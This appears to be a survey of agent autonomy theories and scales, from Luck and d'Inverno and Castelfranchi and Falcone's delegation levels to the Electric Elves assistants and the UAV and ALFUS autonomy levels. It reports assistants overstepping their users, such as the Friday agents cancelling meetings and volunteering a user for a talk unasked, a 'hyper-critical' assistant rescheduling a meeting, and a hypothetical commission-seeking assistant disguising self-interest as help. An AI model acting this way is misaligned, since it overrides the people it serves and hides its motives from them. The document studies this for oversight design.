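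Luck and colleagues represent each motivation by its kind, its strength and whether that strength is fixed. In one simple design, the strongest motivation takes control. Suppose that achievement has a fixed strength of 0.65, while hunger starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 an hour. The robot will fit tyres for six and a half hours and then go to recharge. (The designer would also have to stop it from returning to work after a minute at the charger, when hunger had fallen just below 0.65.)

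This robot "generates" goals only in a modest sense. In the later paper, an autonomous agent retrieves its goals from a repository of known goals, choosing those that best serve its motivations. A goal can therefore be new to the robot's current plans even if its designer already knew of it.

The line between motivations and goals is also less clear for the robot than for greed. Luck and d'Inverno call a describable state of affairs a goal, and their environment includes the attributes of everything in the world. The robot's power level is one of those attributes, so "battery charged" counts as a goal. The robot's builders presumably gave it an achievement motivation because they wanted tyres on cars, so its goals could be traced back to them. The regress ends at the robot only if we decide that installing a motivation does not count as lending a goal. This seems reasonable, since we don't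 usually say that hungry people have borrowed their goals from evolution, but it does not follow from the formal definitions.

### What does it cost to call a cup an agent?

The main benefit is a single account of how people and programs get things to serve their purposes. Luck and colleagues imagine that Steve is using a cup as a paperweight and Mark wants it for tea. Mark could try to drink from it without moving it, ask Steve to release it, or take it and risk an argument. If nobody had been using the cup, he could have taken it without considering anyone else. Getting Steve to help write a paper is different because Steve is autonomous and may refuse. These distinctions would be useful in a system where many programs share printers and databases.

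One drawback is that we cannot tell whether something is an agent by examining it. Luck and d'Inverno describe a half-full cup of lemon tea on a café table. The waiter can regard it as an agent if the customer still seems to be using it, or as an object if it appears to belong to nobody.

A more serious problem is that we can infer almost nothing about what a system can do from its place on the middle level. A cup of coffee, which senses nothing, ranks above a powered robot with cameras and arms but no goal. A rock is an agent while someone is using it to hammer in tent pegs. Programs, including the payroll program that Franklin and Graesser worked to exclude, are agents because people write them for a purpose. Shoham complained that we gain nothing by describing a light switch as a cooperative agent, and the same complaint applies to calling the cup an agent if we want to explain how it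 behaves.

Luck and colleagues also consider what happens if Steve knocks Mark out and uses him as a hat stand. We could then ascribe to Mark the goal of holding hats, although he never agreed to it. They accept this as an unusual case in which an autonomous agent serves someone without choosing to.

The hierarchy is therefore more useful for recording who is using what than for grading systems. Almost all the grading comes from the distinction between agents and autonomous agents.

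### All or nothing, or a matter of degree?

In 1995, Luck and d'Inverno held that a system is either autonomous or not, whatever the context. They contrasted this with the work of Arie Covrigaru and Robert Lindsay, who had listed properties that make a system autonomous to some degree. Castelfranchi, like Luck and d'Inverno, had connected autonomy with motivation, but he treated autonomy as a relation between agents.

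The later paper compares this absolute autonomy with variable autonomy, which is roughly independence from others. If Michael cannot finish a paper alone, he has less variable autonomy with respect to that paper, but his absolute autonomy is unaffected because he generated the goal himself and chose to ask for help. An autonomous agent can even generate the goal of letting someone else decide, as people do when they defer to an expert.

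The two kinds of autonomy also differ in how we could control them. An employer can supervise new staff closely and then gradually let them make more decisions, and a person could do the same with a software agent. But by definition, nobody can adjust absolute autonomy from outside. A designer can only influence such an agent by choosing its motivations. Luck and colleagues warn that this kind of autonomy could be very dangerous in a system that controls tanks or missiles.

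I am not convinced that generating goals has to be all or nothing.

Luck and colleagues write that an agent either can generate its own goals or cannot, but add in brackets that this ignores "possibilities of degrees of goal generation". Their own model easily accommodates such degrees, since one robot might have a single motivation and three goals in its repository, while another has ten motivations and thousands of goals. The definition depends only on whether the set of motivations is empty, but we could also count its members. They do accept that independence is a useful practical approximation to autonomy, partly because it can be measured.

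### Barber and Martin's measure

K. Suzanne Barber and Cheryl Martin of the University of Texas at Austin started work on such a measure in about 1999. In a later statement of their approach, Barber and Martin (2002), in *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, begin with freedom from intervention by any other agent, human or not. No agent is completely free from intervention, so they distinguish three ways in which others can intervene:

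- They can change the agent's environment.
- They can influence its beliefs by giving it information.
- They can help to decide which goals or tasks it pursues.

Barber and Martin define an agent's degree of autonomy, with respect to a goal it is actively pursuing, as the degree to which the process of deciding how to pursue that goal is free from intervention by others. They count only interventions in decisions about goals and tasks, and they score each goal separately. They argue that a thermostat autonomously keeps a room within a temperature range but does not autonomously decide what the range should be. People who disagree about whether a thermostat is autonomous are disagreeing about which of these two matters more.

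*Adaptive decision-making frameworks for dynamic multi-agent organizational change* (Martin and Barber, 2006) represents an arrangement among agents as three sets, (D, G, C). The agents in D decide how to achieve the goals in G, and the agents in C have to carry out the decisions. Slides by Barber, Martin and Graser (2002) show a scale from 0, for a "command-driven" agent that only obeys, to 1, for an agent that decides alone, whether or not it also commands others. Agents that decide by consensus are in between.

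*Sensible Agents* (Barber, Goel and colleagues, 2000) applied these arrangements to simulated naval radars, which interfere with one another if they are close together and use similar frequencies. Each radar has an agent, which can look for a clear frequency by itself, or one agent can act as master and assign frequencies to the others. In a consensus group, every agent works out a plan for the whole group and estimates how much interference would remain, and the group adopts the plan with the lowest estimate.

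Suppose that there are four ships, and that we measure autonomy as each agent's share of the decision-making power. This gives the following illustrative scores for the goal of avoiding interference:

| Arrangement | Ship 1 | Each of the other three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every ship decides for itself | 1 | 1 |
| All four decide by consensus | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Ship 1 commands the others | 1 | 0 |
| Ship 1 has two votes, the others one each | 2/5 | 1/5 |

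Ship 1 gets the same score whether it decides only for itself or commands the whole group, so the score does not measure power over others. An equal share also does not guarantee equal influence. In the consensus procedure, each agent estimates interference from its own model of the world. An agent that has lost track of a nearby radar might underestimate the interference, and the group would then adopt that agent's plan because of the low estimate.

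Leaving out influence over beliefs creates another problem. Ship 2 could falsely tell Ship 3 that every frequency except one is in use. Ship 3 would still decide alone and score 1, although Ship 2 had effectively made the choice. Martin and Barber argue that influence over beliefs affects autonomy only indirectly, because an agent still has to interpret the information it receives. This argument is weaker when the agent can't check that information.

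Combining the scores into one figure is also hard. *Towards a set of Measures for Evaluating Software Agent Autonomy*, by Alonso, Fuertes and colleagues, reports that Barber and Martin suggested taking the mean or sum over all of an agent's goals, but said that this was beyond the scope of their study. If a radar agent scores 1 for protecting its own radar and 1/4 for protecting the group's, its mean is 0.625 and its sum is 1.25. Adding a trivial goal that it pursues alone would raise them to 0.75 and 2.25. Adding a goal on which it only takes orders would lower the mean to about 0.42 and leave the sum unchanged. The result depends on how someone divides the agent's work into goals, as well as on how much each goal matters.

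Alonso and colleagues propose a different set of measures. An agent scores lower for independence if more of the messages it receives are orders to act, and it is also scored on how well it can update its internal state and adapt to new goals. These measures roughly combine freedom from intervention with Russell and Norvig's reliance on experience, although a system can have one without the other.

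Barber and Martin measure autonomy by how an agent pursues a goal, whereas Luck and d'Inverno look at where the goal came from. A robot ordered to search a building and left to plan the search itself would score 1 on Barber and Martin's scale for that goal, but Luck and d'Inverno would call it autonomous only if it also had motivations.

### Three robots, three rankings

Consider three robots:

- A person pilots the first one remotely, choosing where it goes and what it picks up. The robot learns from experience how to keep its balance on loose ground.
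- The second is a factory robot that repeats a fixed series of welds without supervision and never learns.
- The third is Luck and d'Inverno's tyre-fitting robot. Let us assume that it works unsupervised and that its motivations and rules never change with experience.

| Robot | Freedom from intervention | Reliance on own experience | Generating own goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remotely piloted, learns | Last | First | Joint last |
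| Fixed-program | Joint first | Joint last | Joint last |
| Motivated | Joint first | Joint last | First |

Ranking the robots by freedom from intervention exactly reverses their ranking by reliance on experience. If the motivated robot could learn as well as the piloted one, it would be first or joint first in every column. The order of the other two would still depend on which meaning of "autonomous" we chose.

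## How do delegation and help come in degrees?

Barber and Martin score an agent's autonomy separately for each goal. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, had already argued that autonomy is a relation, so we also need to say who or what the agent is autonomous from. He and Rino Falcone later developed a theory of how one agent hands a task to another and how much freedom the other agent has in carrying it out.

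### Autonomous from whom, and about what?

In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) describe an agent's autonomy from others as relative to a goal and a resource it needs for that goal. An agent that lacks the resource depends on whoever can provide it. A freelance translator, for example, may depend on a client for the text, on a publisher for a specialist dictionary and on nobody for the choice of words. Joining a group can reduce an agent's autonomy in some respects and increase it in others. An agency might tell the translator which jobs to take, but also provide the dictionary.

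Castelfranchi's 1995 paper discusses autonomy from the environment, meaning that stimuli do not simply dictate what the agent does, and autonomy from other agents. Autonomy from other agents can be executive, which concerns means, or motivational, which concerns ends. An assistant that has to get someone to Rome and may choose the route has executive autonomy. It has motivational autonomy only if it also has goals of its own. In slides for a later talk, Castelfranchi (2011) calls having one's own goals the "complete/deep/true form" of autonomy.

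Castelfranchi, like Luck and d'Inverno, judges autonomy by whether an agent has its own goals, but also asks what protects the agent's mind from other agents. Castelfranchi's answer is a "double filter" against influence, with one filter for beliefs and one for goals. The agent accepts new information only if it is relevant and credible, and promises or threats can't change what it believes. Offering people money to believe that it is raining, for example, may get them to say so, but not to believe it. Promises can change an agent's goals, but only indirectly, by giving it a reason of its own to adopt someone else's goal. Castelfranchi therefore treats control over one's own beliefs as part of autonomy, while Barber and Martin left influence over beliefs out of their score.

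### Relying on someone, with or without an agreement

Falcone and Castelfranchi set out the theory of delegation most compactly in a workshop paper, *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999). An agent delegates when it needs or likes an action of another agent and includes that action in its own plan. They call the delegating agent the client and the other the contractor. The contractor helps through adoption, which means having a goal because the client has it, and only for as long as the client does.

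The client delegates a task, a pair τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state of the world that results from it. Falcone and Castelfranchi pair the two because anyone who delegates an action also delegates some result of it, and anyone who delegates a result also delegates at least one action that produces it, even without knowing which. They write Delegates(A B τ) when A delegates τ to B, and Adopts(B A τ) when B adopts it for A.

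In weak delegation, the client just exploits something the contractor will do anyway. Suppose that Clara is catching a train with a colleague who always looks up the platform. She decides to follow him and says nothing about it. Falcone and Castelfranchi's conditions for weak delegation are then:

- Clara wants someone to find the platform.
- She believes that her colleague is able to find it.
- She believes that he will do so in time and, since he has intentions, that he intends to.
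- She prefers to get it done through him.
- She has the goal that it gets done through him.
- She has the goal of not doing it herself.

The first four conditions make up Clara's trust in her colleague, and the last two are her decision to rely on him. All six concern Clara's state of mind, so the colleague may not know that she is relying on him. She could also rely on a machine with no mind, in which case the condition about intentions does not apply. Someone who relies on a thermostat to keep a room warm has delegated in this sense.

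Strict delegation requires an agreement. Clara asks her colleague to find the platform, and he accepts. He is now committed to her, believes that she wants the platform found, and intends to find it for her. These facts, and most of the conditions for weak delegation, become mutual beliefs, meaning that both people hold them, know that the other does, and so on. Shoham's welding robot, Calvin, had this relationship with Alfred after promising to do Alfred's welding.

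Forms of delegation differ in when the client comes to believe that the contractor will do the task. In weak delegation, Clara has to predict her colleague's behaviour before relying on him. To make a request, she needs to believe only that he can do the task, and his promise then gives her a reason to expect that he will. *Delegation as a communicative act* restricts the term "delegation" to cases where the client communicates with the contractor, which would exclude weak delegation. This narrower definition is closer to everyday usage, but the broader one helps describe how people rely on machines and on one another without asking.

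### What the client can leave open

Delegation is closed if the client specifies the task completely, and open if the client specifies only a result or an abstract action. "Book the 8:00 train to Rome" is nearly closed, while "get me to Rome by noon" is open. Current profiles of AI agents include a similar dimension called "underspecification".

A client can also leave open whether and when to act. Clara might tell an assistant to order a taxi if she needs one, without saying what counts as needing one. "Order a taxi if it is raining at seven" specifies the condition, but the assistant still has to check the weather. Falcone and Castelfranchi admit in a footnote that this also involves some discretion.

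Clients may use open delegation to save effort or because they lack the skill to work out a plan, but Falcone and Castelfranchi put more weight on ignorance of local and changing facts. For example, Clara can't specify today which platform to use tomorrow, because nobody has assigned it yet. Falcone and Castelfranchi even claim that delegating an action to an autonomous agent always leaves something open, since the agent must at least monitor and adjust its own movements.

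A client who leaves the method open also delegates some thinking, such as searching for a plan and choosing between alternatives. As a result, although each part of the plan is known to someone, there may be no one who knows all of it. Clara may not know how the assistant found the ticket, and the assistant may not know why she is going to Rome.

The client must also settle who checks the result:

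- the contractor
- a third agent
- nobody
- the client

Finally, contractors can show initiative in two ways. They can decide for themselves when to carry out a task they already have, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call *motu proprio*, "of one's own accord". They can also help without being asked, or do more than they were asked. A backup program that waits for a quiet moment shows only the first kind of initiative. Petrie's printer program, which sends an unrequested message about an unprinted file, comes closer to the second.

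A contractor has more autonomy from the client when the client leaves more of the task open, checks less of the work or lets the contractor check it, and delegates more decisions. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat these as a profile and don't combine them into one score. If Clara lets one assistant plan the whole trip but checks every booking, and gives another exact instructions but never checks, their theory describes both arrangements without ranking them. Engineers at the time more often used a single scale of levels of automation.

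The 1999 paper also uses "executive autonomy" more narrowly than Castelfranchi's distinction between means and ends suggests. The term there covers only the freedom to execute a plan that someone else has fully specified. Freedom to choose the plan is "planning autonomy", and freedom to have or find goals is "goal autonomy".

### Five levels of help

A contractor can do exactly what the client delegated, or something else that it expects to be more useful. Suppose Clara has a meeting in Rome at noon and will stay overnight. She asks her assistant to book the 8:00 train and intends to find a hotel herself. Here α is booking the 8:00 train, and g is having a seat on a train that arrives before noon.

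| Level of help | What the assistant does | How this differs from the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literal help | Books the 8:00 train | It doesn't |
| Overhelp | Books the 8:00 train and a hotel | Does more of Clara's plan without changing it |
| Critical help | Learns that track repairs will delay the 8:00, and books the 7:10 | Gets the result by a different action |
| Critical overhelp | Books the 7:10 and a hotel | Does more, and changes the action |
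| Hyper-critical help | Notices that Clara's daughter graduates that day, books no train, and moves the meeting to a video call | Serves a goal Clara had overlooked, and drops both the action and the result |

The first four rows come from two yes-or-no questions: whether the assistant does more than Clara asked, and whether it changes the plan. *Redefining User Expectations*, a 2023 experiment that applies the theory to a museum robot, lists two further levels for an assistant that does less than asked. Sub-help achieves only part of the task, and critical sub-help achieves part of it with a different plan. The seven levels are therefore three amounts of help (less, the same or more), each with or without a change of plan, plus hyper-critical help.

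Neither overhelp nor critical help includes the other, so the levels are not fully ordered. They also require the assistant to know different things. Booking the hotel requires knowing the next step in Clara's plan, while replacing the train requires knowing what the train was for. Hyper-critical help requires knowing about parts of Clara's life unrelated to the trip.

The level also depends on the request. If Clara had said "get me to Rome by noon", booking the 7:10 would have been literal help, because she wouldn't have specified a train to replace. An observer who sees only the booking can't tell which level it belongs to. *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) raises a related problem in programming helpful robots. A planner normally has an explicit goal, but nobody can write down the goal of helping someone without knowing what that person wants, which can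 change during the task.

### When help causes conflict

A well-meaning contractor can still come into conflict with the client by doing something other than what the client asked. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this a collaborative conflict. Most such conflicts end quickly, because the contractor is trying to help and the client has usually "entitled" it to take some initiative. Entitlement means both know that the client has committed not to oppose the contractor's action or be surprised by it.

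The client may object because the help endangers the client's goals. Clara's colleague might have planned to board the 8:00 at a later stop and prepare for the meeting with her, so the earlier train ruins a part of the plan that the assistant didn't know about. If her office has already reserved a hotel, the assistant's booking wastes money. Or Clara may know that the 7:10 stops at a station an hour from the meeting, so she and the assistant disagree about what the new booking will achieve.

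The client may also object because of the contractor's role. A junior assistant who moves a meeting with an important customer may be right about the graduation but have no authority to reschedule. Falcone and Castelfranchi acknowledge that their analysis of plans does not fully cover such conflicts. *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* acknowledges that the client can also be at fault for delegating the wrong thing.

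These conflicts come from a trade-off. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that the better a contractor is at solving problems and choosing between alternatives, the less quickly and passively "obedient" it is. A client who wants the benefit of its judgement has to accept a higher chance of an unexpected result. They report no measurements to support this argument.

Some evidence comes from museum robots. Cantucci and Falcone (2022), in *Collaborative Autonomy*, built the theory into a belief–desire–intention program for Nao, a small humanoid robot, and tested it with 26 people. *Redefining User Expectations* reports a larger test with 84 visitors to the Palazzo delle Esposizioni in Rome. Each visitor told Nao which artistic periods they liked and how well they tolerated crowds, then took two virtual tours on a screen, in random order. For literal help, Nao picked the most important works from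 the visitor's favourite period. For critical help, it also considered other periods and tried to avoid crowded rooms. The experimenters simulated crowding with background noise and degraded images.

Based on statistical models, critical help raised visitors' ratings of the tour by roughly 12% and lowered their ratings of the robot's behaviour by roughly 9%. This looks like the trade-off, but both figures need some caution. For the behaviour rating, visitors said how satisfied they were with the robot's choice "compared to the artistic habits" they had stated, so a robot that departs from those habits on purpose is almost bound to score lower. The model for the tour ratings adjusts for satisfaction with the robot's behaviour, which critical help reduced, so the unadjusted advantage is probably smaller. The advantage was also statistically significant only among visitors who received critical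 help first.

### Electric Elves

Falcone and Castelfranchi intended their levels as a basis for adjustable autonomy, which means changing an agent's level of autonomy while it works. In *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent* (2001), they argue that either side can make the change. The client can tighten or loosen the delegation, and the contractor can ask for instructions or go beyond the ones it has.

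The best-documented early trial of adjustable autonomy was a separate project, Electric Elves, at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes a team of software assistants that served about ten members of a research group around the clock from June to December 2000. Each person had an assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations, order lunch and post the user's location on a web page. It reached people through their workstations, mobile phones and Palm handhelds, some of which had GPS.

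Friday's hardest regular decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. Friday could ask the user, who usually knew better, but the user might not answer, and the other attendees would be waiting in the meantime.

The first version learned from examples. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts and asked what the user wanted done, and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From the answers it learned two decision trees, which are sets of branching yes-or-no tests. One tree chose the action and the other chose whether to ask. If the second tree told it to ask, Friday waited indefinitely, even while colleagues wasted their time in the meeting room. The researchers therefore let it act alone if it received no answer within five minutes. That improved matters, but once the system was running all day it made some serious mistakes:

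- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, having generalised too far from its examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One Friday delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give.

In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, volunteering Tambe was a failed attempt at help beyond the request, based on a wrong idea of what he wanted. The 50 delays were a failure of coordination, because Friday applied its rule correctly each time but did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

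Scerri and colleagues concluded that Friday needed a strategy, a sequence of steps in which control could pass back and forth, rather than a single choice between asking and acting. They write H for giving the decision to the human, A for letting the agent decide, and D for an action that allows more time, such as delaying the meeting. H(5)A means "ask, wait up to five minutes, then decide", which is what the failed version did. Under HDA, the agent asks, then delays the meeting, and decides alone only if there is still no answer.

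To compare strategies, they calculated the expected utility of each. A decision made at time t is worth its expected quality, EQ(t), minus the cost W(t) of having kept people waiting. If P(t) is the probability density of the user's answering at time t, the expected utility of leaving the decision with the user is:

EU = ∫ P(t) × (EQ(t) − W(t)) dt

Delaying a meeting has a cost of its own, but it moves the deadline back and so reduces W for a while.

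An invented example shows when Friday should take back control. Suppose the user's answer is worth 35 points more than Friday's guess, and the user has a constant chance of about 18% of answering in each minute, which makes the average wait five minutes. Waiting one more minute then gains an average of 0.18 × 35, or about 6.3 points. If each minute of waiting loses the other people 2 points, Friday should wait until the user answers. If successive minutes lose them 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, it should wait three minutes and then decide. Scerri and colleagues proved a general version: when the chance of an answer is constant, an agent that has handed over control should take it back only if the loss from waiting accelerates.

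These are some of the expected utilities they calculated for Friday:

| Situation | A | H | HA | HDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous losses for H come from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so their exact size means little and the ranking of the strategies is more informative. Asking first is much better than acting alone for a small meeting, but no better for a large one when the user is away and slow to answer. No strategy is best in every row, which explains why a fixed five-minute limit worked on some occasions and failed badly on others.

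The second version of Friday used a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning under uncertainty. The designer specifies the possible situations, the probability that each action leads from one to another, and the rewards and costs. An algorithm then finds the best action for every situation. Each meeting had 2,800 possible situations, which differed in details such as the time, the user's location and any delays so far. A fourth delay had an infinite cost, which ruled out another run of 50 delays.

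Some users also forbade their Fridays to move meetings to lunchtime, and others required Friday to ask in certain situations. Both the user and Friday could therefore adjust Friday's autonomy, as recommended in the theory of delegation.

Over seven months, the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of these changes without the user. The group also used auctions to choose speakers for its research meetings, with each Friday bidding for its user. The system settled five of the seven auctions automatically, and a person settled the other two because of special circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

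The new version never repeated the four serious mistakes. Its errors were typically small, such as asking a few minutes too early. People now sent very few emails about late meetings, and they ordered lunch through Friday so often that the owner of a local sandwich shop talked about marketing to computers. But users felt they had less privacy with their location on a web page, and some started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting.

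This is good evidence that the second version worked better than the first, but weaker evidence about how well such a system would work elsewhere, because the builders were among the users and there was no comparison group without assistants. It is also unclear how much of the improvement required the elaborate planning method. For the auctions, Scerri and colleagues later found that three lines of code implementing HA closed the bidding within a few hours of when the full method did.

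One of their experiments casts doubt on the idea that an agent should always ask more as the stakes rise. They varied the penalty for changing a meeting and found that Friday would ask its user in the most situations when the penalty was intermediate. When the penalty was low, Friday's mistakes did little harm, so it acted alone. When the penalty was very high, Friday could confidently leave the meeting as it was.

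### Trust, change and the contractor's own goals

Electric Elves adjusts who makes a decision and when. Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory has more dimensions, but in 1999 it did not explain how any of them change over time. They left that explanation to future work and proposed that it start from trust. Clara might trust an assistant to find trains but not to judge which meetings matter, and would then use open delegation for the booking and keep control of her calendar. A single trust score could not explain this arrangement.

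In their 2001 paper, clients change a contractor's autonomy after a "crisis of trust", and contractors change their own when they disagree with how much the client trusts them. A contractor might ask for closer instructions because it has less confidence in itself than the client has in it, or take more initiative because it has more.

*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) followed blind people for three weeks as they used a navigation robot that could also deal with other people for them. Three participants delegated a great deal to the robot throughout. Some others handled encounters themselves at first, then delegated selectively as they gained experience. Their change looks more like a gradual growth of trust than a crisis, and it would not have been visible in a single session.

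The largest omission, which Falcone and Castelfranchi state themselves, is the possibility that the contractor has goals of its own. Every conflict they analyse therefore comes from a wish to help. Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström relax part of this assumption in simulations where agents differ in their willingness to help one another. An agent becomes more willing after completing many tasks and less willing after completing few. Willing agents completed more tasks overall, but only when the need for help was low.

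An unwilling contractor is easy to notice, but a self-interested one can be harder to detect. Suppose Clara's assistant earns a commission from an airline and replaces her train with a flight. She still arrives before noon, so the change meets the description of critical help, and the assistant could defend it in the same words an honest one would use. The levels of help describe only the change, so Clara would have to find out the assistant's reason for it to tell the two apart.

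## How did engineers grade the autonomy of machines and unmanned vehicles?

Twenty years before Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory of delegation, engineers of remotely operated machines used a single scale to grade how a person and a computer can divide a job.

### Ten levels for undersea robots

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their arms and sensors. They found fully autonomous robots appealing in principle, but nobody knew how to build one, and unreliable equipment was very costly at sea. They preferred to add modest computer help to remotely controlled machines and leave at least planning and higher-level decisions to people.

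They arranged the possible kinds of help on a scale of ten levels. Suppose a robot arm has to lift an object off the seabed, and the decision is where to grip it:

| Level | Who lists the possible grips? | Who chooses one? | Who starts the arm? | Does the computer report afterwards? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Operator | Operator | – |
| 2 | Computer helps | Operator | Operator | – |
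| 3 | Computer helps, and recommends one | Operator | Operator | – |
| 4 | Computer | Computer, but the operator can ignore it | Operator | – |
| 5 | Computer | Computer | Computer, if the operator approves | – |
| 6 | Computer | Computer | Computer, unless the operator stops it in time | – |
| 7 | Computer | Computer | Computer | Always |
| 8 | Computer | Computer | Computer | If the operator asks |
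| 9 | Computer | Computer | Computer | If the computer decides to |
| 10 | Computer | Computer, which also decides whether to lift the object at all | Computer | If the computer decides to |

Up to level 4 the computer only advises. At level 5 it can move the arm, but it needs permission each time.

The step from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the operator doesn't respond. A level 5 system keeps waiting for approval, while a level 6 system goes ahead. Friday, the Electric Elves assistant, worked much like a level 6 system while it had its five-minute limit.

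From level 7 to level 9, the computer's control over the arm stays the same and only the reporting changes. Reporting still matters, because the operator can't correct a recurring mistake without hearing about it. But the scale therefore measures two things in turn, first the computer's share of the decision and then how much the operator learns about what happened.

### One scale for each of four functions

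Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, pointed out that the ten levels mainly describe a system's output, meaning its choices and actions. A computer can do a great deal of work before it gets that far. They therefore divided the work into four functions, each with its own degree of automation:

- acquiring information, for example by pointing a sensor or highlighting part of a display
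- analysing it, for example by predicting where an aircraft will be in five minutes
- selecting a decision or action
- carrying out the action

A collision-warning system in a car shows why this helps. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres a second, 40 metres behind a car travelling at a steady 10. The system measures the gap and the speeds by radar, which is acquisition. It then divides the gap by the closing speed and predicts a collision in 4 seconds, which is analysis. When the prediction falls to 2.7 seconds, it sounds an alarm. The alarm in effect recommends one action, braking, which the driver has to carry out.

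If the car also has automatic emergency braking, the system applies the brakes when the prediction falls to 1.2 seconds, which gives the driver 1.5 seconds after the alarm to respond first. By then the gap is 12 metres, and the car must slow at about 4.2 metres per second squared to avoid a crash, which is hard braking but possible on a dry road.

| System | Acquiring | Analysing | Selecting | Carrying out |
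| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance display | High | None | None | None |
| Collision warning | High | High | Low | None |
| Emergency braking | High | High | High | High |

On the ten-level scale, the distance display and a car with no radar would both be at level 1, because neither offers the driver any options, but the profile distinguishes between them.

Parasuraman and colleagues tell designers to choose a degree of automation for each function by first considering its effects on the operator. Designers should ask whether it will reduce mental workload and leave the operator with good situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on well enough to predict what comes next. They should also ask whether it might make people complacent or let their skills decline. They should then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm its mistakes could do. For risky decisions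 in air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues recommend that the computer do no more than suggest an action.

Reliability is hard to achieve when the danger is rare. In a hypothetical example, one approach in 10,000 is dangerous, and the system detects 99% of the dangerous approaches but also reacts to 0.1% of the safe ones. In 10,000 approaches, it will react correctly about once and wrongly about ten times. Drivers might tolerate ten unnecessary beeps for each useful one, but ten unnecessary emergency stops on a motorway would be dangerous. The same radar and analysis can therefore be good enough for a warning but not for braking, which is one reason to make the system brake later than it warns.

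### Levels for unmanned aircraft

Military engineers needed a way to compare aircraft with no pilot on board. In 2000 a Pentagon programme on fixed-wing vehicles asked for a measure of autonomy, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory produced its autonomous control levels. The *UAV Roadmap 2002* (2002), a Pentagon planning document for unmanned aerial vehicles, plots aircraft against them by year:

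1. remotely guided
2. real-time health monitoring and diagnosis
3. adapting to failures and flight conditions
4. replanning the route on board
5. group coordination
6. group tactical replanning
7. group tactical goals
8. distributed control
9. group strategic goals
10. fully autonomous swarms

The first four levels describe one aircraft, and most of the others explicitly describe a group. Taken literally, an aircraft working alone cannot rise above level 4, even if it could plan a whole rescue by itself, while a formation of much simpler aircraft that coordinate by fixed rules reaches level 5. The order makes more sense as a forecast of what the Air Force expected to build next than as a measure of how little help an aircraft needs.

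Bruce Clough of the laboratory explained the thinking behind the levels in *Metrics, Schmetrics!* (2002). The laboratory's team was writing software to replace pilots' decisions, so, according to *The Autonomy Question* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, they asked "why not look at the human effectiveness community for metrics?" They also borrowed the OODA loop, a military model of decision-making in which a pilot observes, orients, decides and acts. Clough's chart describes each level under these four headings, which correspond closely to the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues.

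Clough numbered the levels from 0 to 10, with 0 for a remotely piloted vehicle and 1 for one that carries out a preplanned mission. In the roadmap, level 1 is the remotely guided vehicle, so calling an aircraft "level 1" without naming the scale leaves it unclear whether anyone is steering it.

Other programmes had their own scales. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) describes a ten-level one from the Army and a four-level one from the team behind the X-45, an experimental combat aircraft:

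- Manual operation: the operator directs every mission function, although the aircraft still flies itself.
- Management by consent: the system recommends actions and asks the operator for decisions at key points.
- Management by exception: the system acts when there is too little time for the operator to intervene, but the operator can cancel or redirect its actions within set time limits.
- Fully autonomous: the system acts in the same way and keeps the operator informed, but the description no longer mentions cancelling or redirecting.

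Consent corresponds roughly to level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale and exception to level 6. The "fully autonomous" aircraft is at about level 7, three levels below the top, because it still reports to its operator.

The National Research Council found that the middle levels of such scales often seemed unrelated to one another. It also saw a problem with giving any vehicle a single level, since one mission contains many activities and each can be autonomous to a different degree. A drone might take off by itself, fly a route that a person has planned, and leave target identification entirely to an analyst. The Council proposed recording the number of activities in the mission separately from the system's degree of autonomy in each.

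### ALFUS and its three axes

The most thorough attempt at a common standard began in 2003, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop for more than 20 US government organisations. Seventeen workshops later, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, set out a scheme with three axes:

- Mission complexity rises with the number of subtasks, the precision and teamwork they require, and the amount of replanning the system must do along the way.
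- Environmental complexity depends on such things as terrain, weather, obstacles, radio interference and how quickly conditions change.
- Human independence rises as people spend less time planning for the system or controlling it, and as their instructions become more general. Assigning a whole mission counts as more independence than setting a route.

Of the three axes, only human independence measures autonomy in the usual sense of freedom from intervention. Huang and colleagues justify the other two with the example of a washing machine. It needs no human help during a wash cycle, but they don't think this should give it a high level of autonomy. Its task is simple, and hardly anything unexpected happens inside the drum.

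Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute, an air power research group, also used a washing machine to explain the difference between automation and autonomy, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Penney called it merely automated because it couldn't sense an unbalanced load, stop and rebalance itself. Many newer washing machines can do this, which moves them some way towards autonomy by Penney's criterion but hardly changes their position on the ALFUS axes.

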